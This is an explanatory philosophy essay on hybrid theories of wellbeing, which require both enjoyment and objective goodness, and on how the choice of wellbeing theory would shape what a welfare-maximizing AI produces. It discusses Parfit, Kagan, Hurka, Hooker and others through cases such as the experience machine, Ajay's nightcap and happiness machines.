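# Hybrid theories of wellbeing as a target for a welfare-maximizing AI

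## Why the choice of a theory of wellbeing matters to a welfare maximizer

Philosophers use "wellbeing" or "welfare" to mean what makes a person's life go well for her. This is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Wellbeing is also narrower than the goodness of a life. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a student, Korva, who gives up factory-farmed meat for moral reasons, then enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and loses some of her health. The change makes her life morally better but worse for her.

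Philosophers of wellbeing want to know what benefits a person in itself. Going to the dentist benefits most people, but a person with no teeth gains nothing from going twice a year, so the benefit must lie in something the visit leads to. Money and medicine also benefit people through what they lead to. Philosophers disagree about what these things are ultimately for.

In ordinary life, people rarely have to decide what wellbeing is, and those who disagree about it can still agree to build a hospital. But an artificial agent tasked with maximizing wellbeing needs a measure of it, and the main theories rank the futures open to a powerful agent very differently. Hybrid theories, which make the value of one ingredient of a good life depend on another, seem to some people like a way around this problem.

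### Three pure theories

Most discussions follow the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of wellbeing into three families. Someone who thinks one of them is the whole truth about wellbeing holds a pure theory.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well for the person living it. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, a pleasure's value increases with its intensity and duration and depends on nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with a soul waiting to be born, who can choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels a faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster's contains one (illustrative numbers), the oyster's total matches the human's after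 80,000 years and exceeds it from then on. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, though some hedonists accept that the oyster's life would eventually be better. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this conclusion by counting quality as well as intensity and duration, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare outranks any amount of animal pleasure. But if higher pleasures are better because they are nobler, then something besides pleasantness contributes to wellbeing.

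The other famous case against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person whatever experiences she liked for the rest of her life. It leads towards desire theory because someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write one, and the machine would give her only the experience of doing so.

Desire theory says that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. It suits economists, who can infer people's desires from their choices. But people can want pointless things. Richard Kraut's icicle fanatic spends his winters knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt, with a crew of workers and a fleet of trucks. In *Hybrid Theories*, Christopher Woodard adds the supposition that the man gets no pleasure from it. Kraut thinks that satisfying this desire does him no good at all. Many desire theorists would count only the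 desires a person would have if she knew all the facts, but Woodard notes that this may not help here, since the fanatic does not seem to be mistaken about anything.

According to objective-list theory, certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, benefit a person whatever her attitude to them. A list can leave icicles off, but it faces the opposite complaint. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) observes, something on the list could add to your wellbeing even if it left you "utterly cold and uninterested". Heathwood gives two examples. Doualy, a student, dutifully acquires a working knowledge of medieval Japanese history, but she has no interest in it, never finds a use for it and is never glad she learned it. Ira keeps up friendships through his twenties because people have told him he should. He gets nothing from them, and when he finally lets them go, he wonders why he waited so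 long. A person with Doualy's expertise, Ira's friends and a row of prizes that meant as little to her would be a joyless achiever. Her life would score well on a list of knowledge, friendship and achievement, but hardly anyone would envy her. List theorists can answer that some goods already include a positive attitude, so that nobody really has friends and feels nothing. Woodard grants that this weakens the objection, but knowledge includes no such attitude, and a person could have a good that does include one and still not care about having it.

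These cases have not settled the argument. Heathwood, who favours subjective theories, thinks a life spent on something pointless may lack meaning and still be good for the person living it. John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that this was the good for him. A list theorist can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that a theory may be both élitist and true.

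### What a welfare maximizer is

A welfare maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available outcome scores highest on a given measure of wellbeing. No theory of wellbeing implies that anyone should build such an agent. The Happier Lives Institute's short guide *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) separates the question of what wellbeing is from two others: whether it is the only thing good in itself, and whether people ought always to maximize it. A hedonist, for example, can believe that justice limits what anyone may do for the sake of pleasure. Anyone who builds a welfare maximizer has answered yes to both of those other questions, at least for the machine.

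*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in a 2002 book, to program a superintelligence to maximize human happiness. The proposal raised the question of how the program would judge its own success, since a program that counted smiles might produce smileys instead of happiness. Hibbard and others replied that a system that reduced happiness to a number of smileys would hardly be intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

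That exchange was about proxies. Exam scores track understanding until teachers start teaching to the test, and a count of smiles would similarly stop tracking happiness once a machine tried to maximize it. But even if engineers solved the proxy problem completely, and gave the machine perfect measures of pleasure, of whether people are getting what they want, and of knowledge, friendship and achievement, it would still need a way to decide which measure to increase or how to combine them. Better measures would not settle that, and neither would a smarter machine, unless intelligence happens to bring the truth about wellbeing with it.

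### Why the theories agree now and would part later

At present, the choice of theory makes little practical difference. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives two reasons. We usually help people by giving them things that are useful for almost anything, such as money, health or education. The objective goods that people say they want also mostly improve their experiences. A woman cured of malaria, for example, feels better, can do more of what she wants, and can go back to school, so hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would all fund her treatment.

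The theories already disagree in some cases. The Happier Lives Institute notes that a high income raises life satisfaction more than moment-to-moment happiness, so a hedonist and a certain kind of desire theorist should value a pay rise differently. Scott Alexander describes larger disagreements in his Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). Scandinavian countries rank first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask how much positive emotion people feel, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful their lives are. People who disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica can still agree that both are happier than North Korea.

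Theories of wellbeing tend to agree in practice because, in humans, pleasure, wants and knowledge occur together and reinforce one another. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this agreement a contingent fact about our world, and an agent that can design minds can undo it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is about the claims such minds might have on resources, but its examples clearly show separate ways to do this.

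Evolution has made pleasure scarce, and hunger, boredom and tolerance limit it further. Shulman and Bostrom also think there are evolutionary reasons for the worst pains to be stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end all an animal's remaining chances to reproduce, whereas no single meal or mating matters as much to reproduction per second. A designer would not be bound by these pressures, and could build minds that feel pleasures as intense as the worst torments and don't get bored.

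Desires are even easier to satisfy. A designer could give a mind the desire that there exist at least fourteen stars, or that a certain red button be pressed at least once, and the mind would then have everything it wanted. If preferences are defined by goal-directed behaviour, as on a functional view, the mind would not even need to be conscious. The Happier Lives Institute cites an argument, which it calls "automaximisation", that people who can choose the desires that count could in principle make their lives go as well as possible by choosing trivial ones. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine minds with more of the goods on an objective list. These minds start life with extensive moral knowledge, never do wrong, and maintain friendships that are more numerous, deeper and far longer-lasting than people can have.

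Three maximizers with the same resources, each following a different pure theory of wellbeing, would try to fill the world with different kinds of minds. A hedonist maximizer would create blissful minds, which need not have friends. A desire-satisfaction maximizer would create minds with satisfied desires, such as a wish about a red button, and these minds would need neither bliss nor friends. An objective-list maximizer would create minds that have goods such as friendship.

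It is unclear how much of this could happen. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built machine could be conscious. If none can, a hedonistic maximizer would have to work with brains. Shulman and Bostrom expect that radically changing the balance of pleasure and pain in living humans would take more resources than building new minds, and might destroy the people it was meant to help. But even without digital minds, the theories would diverge if an agent could raise pleasure, desire fulfilment or objective goods without raising the other two.

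Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss but without meaningful autonomy or growth. If only conscious experience matters, this may be about as good as a future can get, but on an objective-list theory it may have lost almost everything of value. An objective-list theorist would welcome a future full of striving, achievement, understanding, beauty and close company, while a hedonist would see it as a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines.

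Moorhouse and MacAskill do not give the desire theorist's verdict on the happiness machines, which depends on what the machines want. If their makers gave them only the desire to go on feeling as they do, that desire is satisfied, and the desire theorist has little to object to. If they want nothing, the future contains bliss but, according to desire theory, no wellbeing. The table compares the happiness machines' future with two others. Its remaining entries follow from the definitions of the theories.

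| Future | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective-list theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness machines, in bliss without autonomy or growth | Close to the best possible | Anything from nothing to excellent, depending on what they want | Almost everything lost |
| Minds whose only desire is that a red button be pressed, and it has been | Worth nothing, unless they also feel pleasure | Close to the best possible | Almost everything lost |
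| Long lives of friendship, understanding and achievement | Good, but a great waste of resources | Good, but a costly way to fulfil desires | Close to the best possible |

Whether an objective-list theory gives a future of happiness machines a low score depends on how the theory combines the goods on its list. Moorhouse and MacAskill define these theories as adding goods like knowledge and friendship to conscious experience, so pleasure is on the list and a future of bliss is not entirely worthless. Their essay separately models the value of a whole future as a product of factors, so a zero in any factor makes the whole future worth zero.

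Alexander's post illustrates the general pattern with the San Francisco Bay Area's transit system. The lines share track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so a passenger travelling within that stretch can take any of them. Past West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Alexander starts from a milder idea, that the person with the strongest grip is rarely the one with the strongest arm, but doubts that it covers the moral case. The person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, whereas a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nervous tissue an abomination rather than a second-best outcome.

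A person with a slightly wrong theory of wellbeing does nearly as much good as she would with the right one, because the two theories largely agree about the outcomes she chooses among. But an agent that picks the top-scoring outcome from a very wide range has no reason to limit itself to outcomes on which the theories agree.

### Hybrid and pluralist theories

Woodard thinks several philosophers came to hybrid theories because the counterexamples to each pure theory seem to support its rival. The case of the icicle fanatic makes it seem that wellbeing requires objective value. The cases of Ira and Doualy make it seem that wellbeing requires the person's own engagement, but theories based on engagement are open to the icicle counterexample again, so perhaps each side is partly right.

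A pluralist theory of wellbeing includes several separate goods, each adding to wellbeing independently of the others. If pleasure and achievement are both goods, for example, a life goes better for having more of either. In a hybrid theory, what one factor contributes to wellbeing depends on the presence or amount of another. The two kinds of theory are easy to confuse because both include several factors, and Woodard distinguishes them by separating two questions.

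Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, separates two questions about wellbeing. The first is which things make up a person's wellbeing, which he calls constituents. The second is what explains why a given thing is a constituent, and he calls whatever explains this a factor. Three people may agree that pleasure is a constituent while one says this is because it is pleasurable, another because it satisfies desires, and the third because Dionysus made it so. Pluralism is the claim that there is more than one kind of constituent. A hybrid theory makes a claim about factors, and it may have only one kind of constituent.

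The most common hybrid theory is joint requirement, which Woodard calls the joint necessity model. On this theory, something benefits a person only if it is good and she enjoys or wants it, so her wellbeing consists only of episodes in which both conditions hold. Doualy's knowledge does not benefit her at all because it fails the second condition, but the same knowledge would count in full for a student who loves medieval Japan.

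Suppose that, on a pluralist theory that lists knowledge and pleasure, the knowledge Doualy would gain from her history course adds three units to her wellbeing. It adds three whether she is bored or fascinated, and any pleasure she takes in the course is counted separately. Her total score can therefore be written as the sum of a part that depends only on knowledge and a part that depends only on pleasure. A hybrid theory's score cannot be divided this way, because the value of the course depends on how she responds to it. Woodard treats the joint requirement as the strict case, in which one factor contributes nothing without the other. His broader category, holism, also allows theories on which unenjoyed knowledge is worth something and enjoyed knowledge is worth more.

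Even when people agree on what is good for humans, a welfare maximizer needs to know why it is good. One person might think pleasure benefits people because it is pleasant, and another because feeling pleasure fulfils human nature. Both would give any living human the same advice, but they may disagree about whether pleasure benefits a new kind of mind whose nature does not involve it. A maximizer that can make new kinds of mind will face that question immediately.

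### The outcome test and the neutrality test

People have two hopes for a hybrid theory. One is that a machine maximizing it would produce a future that is not a disaster according to any of the main theories. The outcome test for this is whether the future a hybrid recommends keeps much of the value that was achievable according to each pure theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a way to quantify "much". They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and they use gambles to measure everything in between. If a hedonist thinks some future is exactly as good as a fifty-fifty chance of the best feasible future or extinction, its value for her is one half. They call a future worth more than half "mostly-great" and one worth more than nine tenths "near-best". The outcome test takes the single future that the hybrid ranks highest and gives it three values, one on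 each pure theory's own scale. The happiness machines might score near 1 on the hedonist's scale and near 0 on the list theorist's, in which case they would fail. Because each value is a fraction of the best feasible future's value on that theory, nobody needs to say how much friendship is worth a given amount of bliss. The line at one half is a convenience, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is nothing magical about it.

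The other hope, which the neutrality test is meant to test, is that people can adopt a hybrid without judging which theory of wellbeing is correct. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, reviews hedonic, desire, objective-list and perfectionist theories (perfectionists hold that a good life exercises human capacities excellently). It proposes an approach that "would not choose one of these theories over the others". It treats the elements of these theories as interacting parts of flourishing: virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness.

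The interactions between goods such as virtue and happiness are mostly causal, and they hold in the cases where the theories agree. Virtue tends to make people happy. But an AI that can make people happy without virtue needs to know whether their wellbeing is missing anything, and it cannot learn this from the usual causal link.

Whether a hybrid theory passes either test has to be worked out for that particular theory. Woodard warns against any claim that begins "all hybrid theories solve this problem", because hybrid theories may agree on the factors and differ about everything else. A hybrid may also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a group of designers decides, after years of argument, that pleasure in worthless things counts for half as much as pleasure in good ones, and builds a machine on that basis. The future it makes might be fine by every theory's standard, but the designers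 would still have judged in some detail what wellbeing is. Suppose another group avoids that judgment by choosing at random how much weight pleasure gets against knowledge and friendship. If pleasure gets nearly all the weight, the machine may produce the happiness machines that list theorists object to.

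## Wellbeing as enjoyment of what is good

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, reviews hedonism, desire theory and objective-list theory and declines to choose between them. Near the end, he mentions another theory that someone might offer as a combination of what is most plausible in the others. He noted that many philosophers had been convinced hedonists while many others were just as convinced that hedonism was a gross mistake, and he suggested how both sides could have gone wrong.

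Parfit writes that some hedonists take a rival theory's list of goods, such as knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of beauty, and ask whether these would be good for a person who neither enjoyed them nor wanted them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that the value must lie in the enjoyment. But this follows only if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. G. E. Moore rejected that assumption in 1903 with his principle of organic unities, which holds that a whole can be worth more than its parts would be worth on their own.

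Suppose, for illustration, that understanding a proof is worth nothing to a student who finds it boring, that delight in something trivial is also worth nothing, and that delight in understanding the proof is worth ten units. Removing either the delight or the understanding loses all ten units. On this basis, the hedonist credits ten units to delight and the list theorist credits ten to understanding, which adds up to twenty for something worth ten. Both have measured the loss from removing one part and mistaken it for what that part is worth alone.

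Parfit suggests that what is good for someone is to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things. Each side in the old dispute, he says, "put forward as sufficient something that was only necessary". He doesn't claim that this theory is true, and he leaves parts of it vague. He says that either half without the other would have "little or no value", but a theory on which each half has a little value alone differs from one on which it has none. He also moves between pleasure and wanting as if they were the same. For him they nearly are, since he thinks pleasures are alike in being wanted while people are having them. Even so, Woodard finds it unclear whether Parfit means enjoying good things, getting the good things one wants, or enjoying getting them.

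### Enjoyment, pursuit and meaning

Other philosophers have mostly picked one attitude. In *Well-being as enjoying the good*, Kagan (2009) argues that a person is well off if and only if there are objective goods in her life and she takes pleasure in having them. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, similarly describes wellbeing as "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". By excellence he means the goodness of whatever deserves love or admiration, and he holds that things are excellent by resembling God. Someone who doesn't share his theology can still accept that wellbeing is enjoyment of the excellent, but she needs her own account of which things are excellent. Everyone who accepts the joint requirement needs an account of which things are good, and Woodard observes that most of them have spent more time on the attitude.

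Joseph Raz gives pursuit the role that Kagan and Adams give enjoyment. He holds that wellbeing is mainly success, through one's own efforts, in worthwhile long-term goals such as projects, relationships, ambitions and commitments. Worthless goals don't count, he argues, because people pursue their goals believing them to be worthwhile, so someone who succeeds in a worthless goal still fails by her own standard. This makes the requirement of objective worth seem less like a judgment imposed on her from outside.

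In 1994, Richard Kraut named three conditions for a good life: the person must love something, it must be worth loving, and she must stand in the right relation to it. By "love" he seems to have meant a range of attitudes, including wanting. By 2007 he had dropped desire fulfilment from his account, and Fanciullo (2020) reports in *Reviving Hedonism* that by 2018 he had also given up the idea that wellbeing is enjoying the good.

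Susan Wolf holds that meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". On her view, a thrilling but worthless activity gives a life no meaning, and neither does a worthy one that the person finds boring. But she regards meaning as only one element of a good life. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, also reads her as allowing that attraction and worth each have some value without the other. Heathwood, in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want*, holds that how meaningful a life is can vary independently of how well off the person is. So one can accept Wolf's account of meaning and still reject the theory that wellbeing requires both attraction and worth.

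Several of these philosophers allow exceptions to the rule their views share. Raz calls success in our goals the "major determinant" of wellbeing, and allows that biological needs matter too. On Hurka's reading, Kagan allows that other enjoyment can do a person a little good. The strict rule is still the best place to start, because its consequences are clear and the exceptions are usually added to fix problems with it.

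### What the rule rejects

In Woodard's statement of the rule, a thing is a constituent of a person's wellbeing if and only if, and because, she engages with it in the right way and it is objectively good. To see how this works with amounts, let E be how much a person enjoys a particular thing and G how good that thing is. Some function f gives the thing's contribution to her wellbeing, and the joint requirement says only that

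f(E, 0) = 0 and f(0, G) = 0.

Multiplying E by G satisfies this, as do many other functions. If we also assume that contributions add up across a life, her wellbeing is the sum of f over everything in it.

Mindless bliss has a G of zero, so it contributes nothing however intense or long-lasting it is. The joyless achiever also scores nothing, because her E is zero even for the many things in her life with a high G.

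Pluralism guarantees neither result. If wellbeing is pleasure plus knowledge, and a scholar's knowledge adds fifty units, then sixty units of pleasure from rolling in mud would more than make up for having no knowledge. Hurka thinks this is why simple pluralism doesn't fully meet the objections to the pure theories. A pluralist might let each good count for more when a life has less of it, but Hurka grants that enough pleasure could still, in principle, outweigh everything else. On the hybrid view, no amount of pleasure adds to wellbeing when f is zero.

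The rule also requires that the enjoyment be of the good thing itself. Hurka imagines someone who reads poetry without pleasure while enjoying chocolate or a massage. He distinguishes the requirement that her pleasure be about the poetry from the requirement that the pleasure and the reading both actually occur in her life. She meets the second requirement but not the first. He thinks that Parfit and Wolf sometimes blur the two.

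Fanciullo objects that Woodard's rule doesn't settle what wellbeing consists of. If a surgeon loves her work, the work may benefit her on condition that she enjoys it, the enjoyment may benefit her on condition that the work is good, or each may benefit her on condition that the other is present. Fanciullo rejects all three options. If the work is what benefits her, its value for her must be latent until pleasure activates it, and he can't see why pleasure would have that power if it isn't itself a benefit. If the enjoyment is what benefits her, then pleasure in worthless things benefits nobody, which he finds incredible. The third option has both problems.

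The complaint about dormant value seems weak. On the view in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, cat ownership itself is good for a person who takes pleasure in it, and her pleasure explains why. Woodard also mentions an option that is not among Fanciullo's three. The constituent of wellbeing could be the whole, enjoying the good, in which case neither part has dormant value. The complaint about worthless pleasures is harder to answer.

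### What Kagan leaves to settle

Kagan emphasizes that a hybrid theory must do more than choose its two conditions. It must also specify, for example, what the person has to think of what she enjoys. Kagan's version seems to require her to believe that it is good. That would exclude a man who is pleased to be reading poetry only because it will impress someone he wants to sleep with. But it would also exclude a small child who adores her grandmother and has no beliefs about value, and a mathematician who delights in proofs but believes on philosophical grounds that nothing is objectively good. Hurka's looser condition allows a person to enjoy something either for its goodness or for the properties that make it good, so the child qualifies if she loves her grandmother's kindness.

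The good may also have to cause the pleasure. Suppose a vain man has devoted friends and takes pleasure in having them, but would believe he had them and be just as pleased if he had none. His friends do not cause his pleasure. Kagan requires a proper connection between the pleasure and the good, which includes the pleasure's depending on the good. Woodard asks what kind of causation is the right kind. If news of a successful experiment gives a scientist a seizure that leaves her euphoric about her career, the experiment has caused her pleasure, but presumably not in the right way.

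People may also enjoy an achievement only long after it happens. Adams considers someone who swam the English Channel and was mostly weary, anxious and cold in the water. He would still count the swim as something she enjoys in her life if she savours the achievement. Requiring the pleasure and the achievement to coincide would exclude much of what people are proudest of. But Woodard thinks we might be uncomfortable if years or decades separate them. Suppose a woman writes a fine book at thirty, hates every page, and first takes pride in it at seventy. A defender of the theory has to say whether the book benefited her at thirty, at seventy, or in her life as a whole but at no particular time.

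The last question is how the amounts combine. For Kagan, a person's wellbeing can depend on how much pleasure she takes in a thing, how valuable it is, and how fully she has it (a fluent speaker of French has more of that good than a beginner). Woodard quotes an example of Heathwood's in which someone wants to reward a friend with a concert. The friend would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would mildly enjoy one by Miles Davis, but the theory Heathwood is criticizing rates Davis as much more worthy of enjoyment. Suppose, for illustration, that the friend's enjoyment is 9 for Madonna and 3 for Davis, and the worth of the music is 2 and 10. If the formula multiplies enjoyment by worth, Davis scores 30 and Madonna 18, so the friend gets the concert she would enjoy less. Heathwood thinks this can't be right, since nobody thinks about rewarding a friend this way.

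A formula that gives enjoyment priority avoids this. If it squares enjoyment before multiplying, for example, Madonna wins by 162 to 90. Woodard concludes that the joint requirement does not by itself create or avoid this problem. The drawback of favouring enjoyment is that a big enough thrill in the least valuable good that qualifies will outweigh a modest pleasure in a great one.

The rule also covers only what makes a life go well, so theorists who accept it may still disagree about what makes a life go badly. The natural counterpart is that something harms a person only if it is objectively bad and she suffers from it. A toothache is hard to fit under this rule. If the pain is bad by itself, then a feeling can harm her without being directed at anything bad, even though no feeling can benefit her unless it is directed at something good. If it isn't, the theorist has to identify something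 bad about the tooth, other than the pain, that she is suffering from.

### Ajay's nightcap

The joint requirement implies that neither enjoyment nor what is good can benefit a person without the other, and critics have tried to refute both claims. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker tests pleasure, achievement, knowledge and autonomy. For each, he imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of that good, and asks which life is better for the person living it.

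Hooker argues that pleasure adds to wellbeing using the example of Ajay, who has had some success, no matter how much, in worthwhile goals. Someone then introduces Ajay to a drink he can savour every night before bed, or he starts having particularly pleasant dreams. He isn't pursuing any goal through these pleasures, but Hooker thinks they increase his wellbeing, if only a little.

Raz considers such pleasures, like lying on a beach in the sun or seeing a pretty rose, and says that they make his life no better. They would if he were a beach bum or a flower lover, because they would then contribute a tiny bit to the success of something he was committed to. Otherwise they are valuable as pleasures but have no bearing on his life as a whole. Hooker agrees that a rose means more to a flower lover, but he doesn't see why it should follow that the rose doesn't benefit anyone else.

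Hooker adds that perhaps no amount of passive pleasure is worth choosing over a significant amount of the other goods. One attraction of the joint requirement was that bliss could never outweigh achievement. Hooker's ranking would also ensure this, while still allowing that Ajay gains something from his drink.

Fanciullo presses the objection with a starker comparison between a life that contains only pleasures in things without objective worth and no life at all. Under the strict rule, both are worth zero to the person. Fanciullo thinks that most people would prefer the pleasant life, other things being equal, even if its pleasures were vile.

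A defender can reject these judgements. Woodard points out that this leaves her no worse off than a hedonist who denies that unenjoyed achievements benefit anyone, and people don't usually treat that denial as a decisive objection to hedonism. The joint theorist thinks that achievement counts when the person enjoys it, which might seem less consistent than the hedonist's view that it never counts, but this follows from taking both conditions to be necessary.

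Adams and Kagan have a cleverer reply, which is that the pleasure may itself be enjoyment of something good. Adams suggests that physical pleasure is normally enjoyment of healthy life, which he believes is an excellence. Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. If so, Ajay meets both conditions when he sips his drink, and the strict rule gives the answer Hooker wanted. Woodard notes that this doesn't cover pleasures that aren't sensory, such as someone's pleasure in counting grains of sand. Ajay's dreams may be another example.

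If every sensory pleasure is enjoyment of something good, as this reply implies, then a lifetime of chocolate or artificially induced bliss also meets both conditions, and the rule no longer excludes it. Kagan could say that a body's goodness is small. But if contributions grow with the amount of pleasure, and nothing caps what a small good can contribute, enough bliss will still outweigh a life of love and discovery, as it did for the pluralist. Adams concedes less. He says only that physical pleasure is "normally" enjoyment of healthy life, so bliss in a wrecked body might not qualify.

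### The achiever who feels nothing

The best-known case against requiring enjoyment for wellbeing is Alexander Sarch's, which Hurka retells. A person can't feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke, but he achieves many remarkable goals. Sarch thinks this person's life is better than if he had spent it watching paint dry, just as joylessly.

How much Sarch's case counts against a hybrid theory depends on which attitude the theory requires. On Kagan's version, the man's achievements add nothing to his wellbeing because he can't enjoy them. But he pursues his goals, and presumably wants to reach them, so on Raz's version he may be doing very well. He also seems to meet Parfit's condition of being engaged in these activities and strongly wanting to be, though Parfit says elsewhere that knowledge entirely without pleasure has no value. So the case may only be a reason for hybrid theories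 to require wanting or pursuing rather than enjoying.

Kagan can give a different reply by distinguishing how well a person's life is going from how well off she is. He suspects that when someone's life contains objective goods in which she takes no pleasure, her life may be going fairly well although she isn't particularly well off. On this view, Sarch's example shows that the man's life is more impressive than one spent watching paint, but not that his achievements did him any good. Woodard recognizes that the objector may insist that her intuition was about wellbeing all along, and it is hard to know how anyone could check this.

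Hooker gives less exotic cases. Someone might stumble on important wisdom, or fall into a rewarding relationship, without having aimed at either, and not appreciate its value until very late in life. She might then think that she had been better off than she knew. Hooker argues that if this thought can be true, it would have been true even if she had died without ever thinking it. He also imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years and finally sees that it was a blessing, perhaps the only significant good in her life. Her distress was a loss, but he thinks the relationship was adding to her wellbeing all along.

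Raz requires only that a person throw herself into the activity or relationship, free of resentment, self-hatred and the like. She needn't reflect on it and approve. Hooker wants to drop even the first requirement, but his examples are more persuasive because of how they end. A woman who eventually comes to treasure a relationship does enjoy it, and if Adams is right about the Channel swimmer, a defender of the hybrid view can say that late enjoyment is enough. A clearer test is the woman who resents the relationship until she dies. She is rather like Ira, whose dutiful friendships, many people think, did him no good.

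A related objection to versions based on desire is that some people lack the desire. If a man has no wish for friends, these versions imply that friendship can't benefit him, however good it is. William Lauinger replies that normal people do desire the basic objective goods. Woodard groups this reply with Adams's claim about bodily pleasure, since both try to show that where one condition holds, the other usually does too. Lauinger's reply offers some reassurance about actual people, but as a defence of the theory it faces an argument from the appendix where Parfit suggested his combination. Parfit considers a desire theorist who admits that her theory would be wrong about people with bizarre preferences, but replies that real people, once they knew the facts, would always prefer what is good for them. He thinks this defence is inadequate because she has already abandoned the theory for the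 imagined cases. Lauinger's reply has the same weakness if a friendship could benefit the man who doesn't want one.

### Hurka's argument that both halves are objective

Thomas Hurka objects that defenders of the joint requirement have misdescribed their own theory, and that it is less attractive when described correctly.

One argument begins with a reader who enjoys chocolate while a poem bores her. Her pleasure adds nothing to the value of reading the poem, so an attitude can't count just because it is a pleasure. The pleasure must be about the poetry. It must also fit its object, since a man who loves counting blades of grass takes pleasure in what he is doing, yet the combination has no special value. But whether a pleasure fits doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to it. Pleasure in poetry is appropriate whether or not the reader also takes pleasure in being someone who enjoys it. Hurka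 identifies fitting attitudes with virtue, and Kagan calls pleasure in an objective good a form of virtue. Virtue is often on objective lists, so the supposedly subjective half of the theory involves an objective good.

Whether pleasantness still has any role depends on what the theorist thinks about negative attitudes. Suppose a man is ashamed of a malicious desire. His shame fits its object as well as pleasure fits poetry. If that combination also has extra value, then the extra value depends on fit and not on pleasantness, and the theory joins two objective things, a state and the right response to it. If it doesn't, an attitude must be both fitting and pleasant to add value, and Hurka asks why. He thinks a claim of organic unity is plausible only where the parts stand in some significant relation. Pleasure is a fitting response to poetry, as regret is to failure, but he sees no such relation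 between poetry and mere pleasantness, which pleasure in reading shares with pleasure in chocolate.

Described this way, each half looks more valuable alone than Parfit allowed. Hurka supposes that Picasso paints, and Tiger Woods plays golf, only for the money. Either would count blades of grass instead if it paid better. Hurka also fills their lives with other pleasures, including love, good food and, for Woods, walks down sunny fairways, so that a lack of pleasure can't explain any shortfall in their wellbeing. According to the strict rule, the painting and the golf add nothing to their wellbeing, and they would be just as well off earning the same money by counting grass. Hurka finds this too high-minded and thinks their lives are considerably better than they would be if they counted grass.

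Hurka gives the example of Aristotle, whose beliefs about physics were largely false. If Aristotle took pleasure in what he thought was his knowledge of the laws of motion, his pleasure was a fitting response to knowledge he didn't have. Hurka sees no reason to deny that this pleasure was significantly good. People already think well of someone who is pleased because she reasonably but wrongly believes another person is happy.

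If a good and the enjoyment of it each have substantial value alone, a plain sum may explain the cases used to support hybrid theories. Suppose, with invented figures, that knowledge is worth 5, a fitting attitude to it 3, and the pleasantness of that attitude 2. A scholar who enjoys her subject gets 10 and one who finds it dull gets 5. The dull life is worse, as the joint theorist says, but the sum accounts for the gap without giving the whole any extra value. Hurka concludes that the intuitions behind hybrid theories no longer favour them so clearly over a simple pluralism, though he doesn't claim to have refuted hybrid theories.

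A defender can accept much of this. Woodard allows for hybrids with two objective factors, so the joint requirement still counts as a hybrid under Hurka's relabelling. The theory can also still answer the complaint about goods that people feel nothing for, since the scholar has to feel the pleasure even if it counts only because it fits.

She can also resist the cases. She can apply Kagan's distinction again to Picasso and Woods, and say that the painting makes Picasso's life more distinguished, but that he doesn't care about that and it does nothing for him. Hooker proposes testing such claims by asking whether we feel sympathy for a person who lacks the thing. He expects that we would feel it for someone without achievements, unless other goods made up for the lack. But if Woods gave up golf for equally well-paid grass-counting, kept every pleasure he had, and never regretted it, it is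 not obvious that anyone should feel sorry for him. Aristotle is a poor test because he really was inquiring, even though his conclusions were wrong, and rational activity was one of the goods on Parfit's list. A better test would be a woman whom a hypnotist has convinced that she made a great discovery. It is easier to deny that her pride does her much good, though a hedonist would not deny it.

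A defender may instead fall back on Parfit's "little" and say that enjoyment and objective goods are each worth something alone, and more when combined. This view accommodates Ajay, Sarch's achiever, Picasso and Aristotle all at once, but it no longer rules out that enough mindless bliss could make a life go well.

To keep the strict rule, she has to answer Hurka's question about why a pleasant response should matter when a fitting but painful one does not. The complaint about Ira and Doualy suggests an answer. Neither was in favour of having friendship and knowledge in their lives, so it seemed wrong to say that these things had benefited them. A man ashamed of his malice is responding correctly, but he isn't in favour of anything his life contains. On this answer, the person's own approval has to be present, and pleasure matters because it is one way of approving.

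## Wellbeing as goods the person endorses

If pleasure counts only because it is a way of favouring something, a theorist might as well require the favourable attitude directly. Under the endorsement condition, nothing in a person's life benefits her, or benefits her fully, unless she approves of it. Approval can differ from enjoyment. A man trying to give up gambling may enjoy every minute at the roulette table but disapprove of being there, and a woman nursing her dying father may enjoy very little of it but be certain that it belongs in her life.

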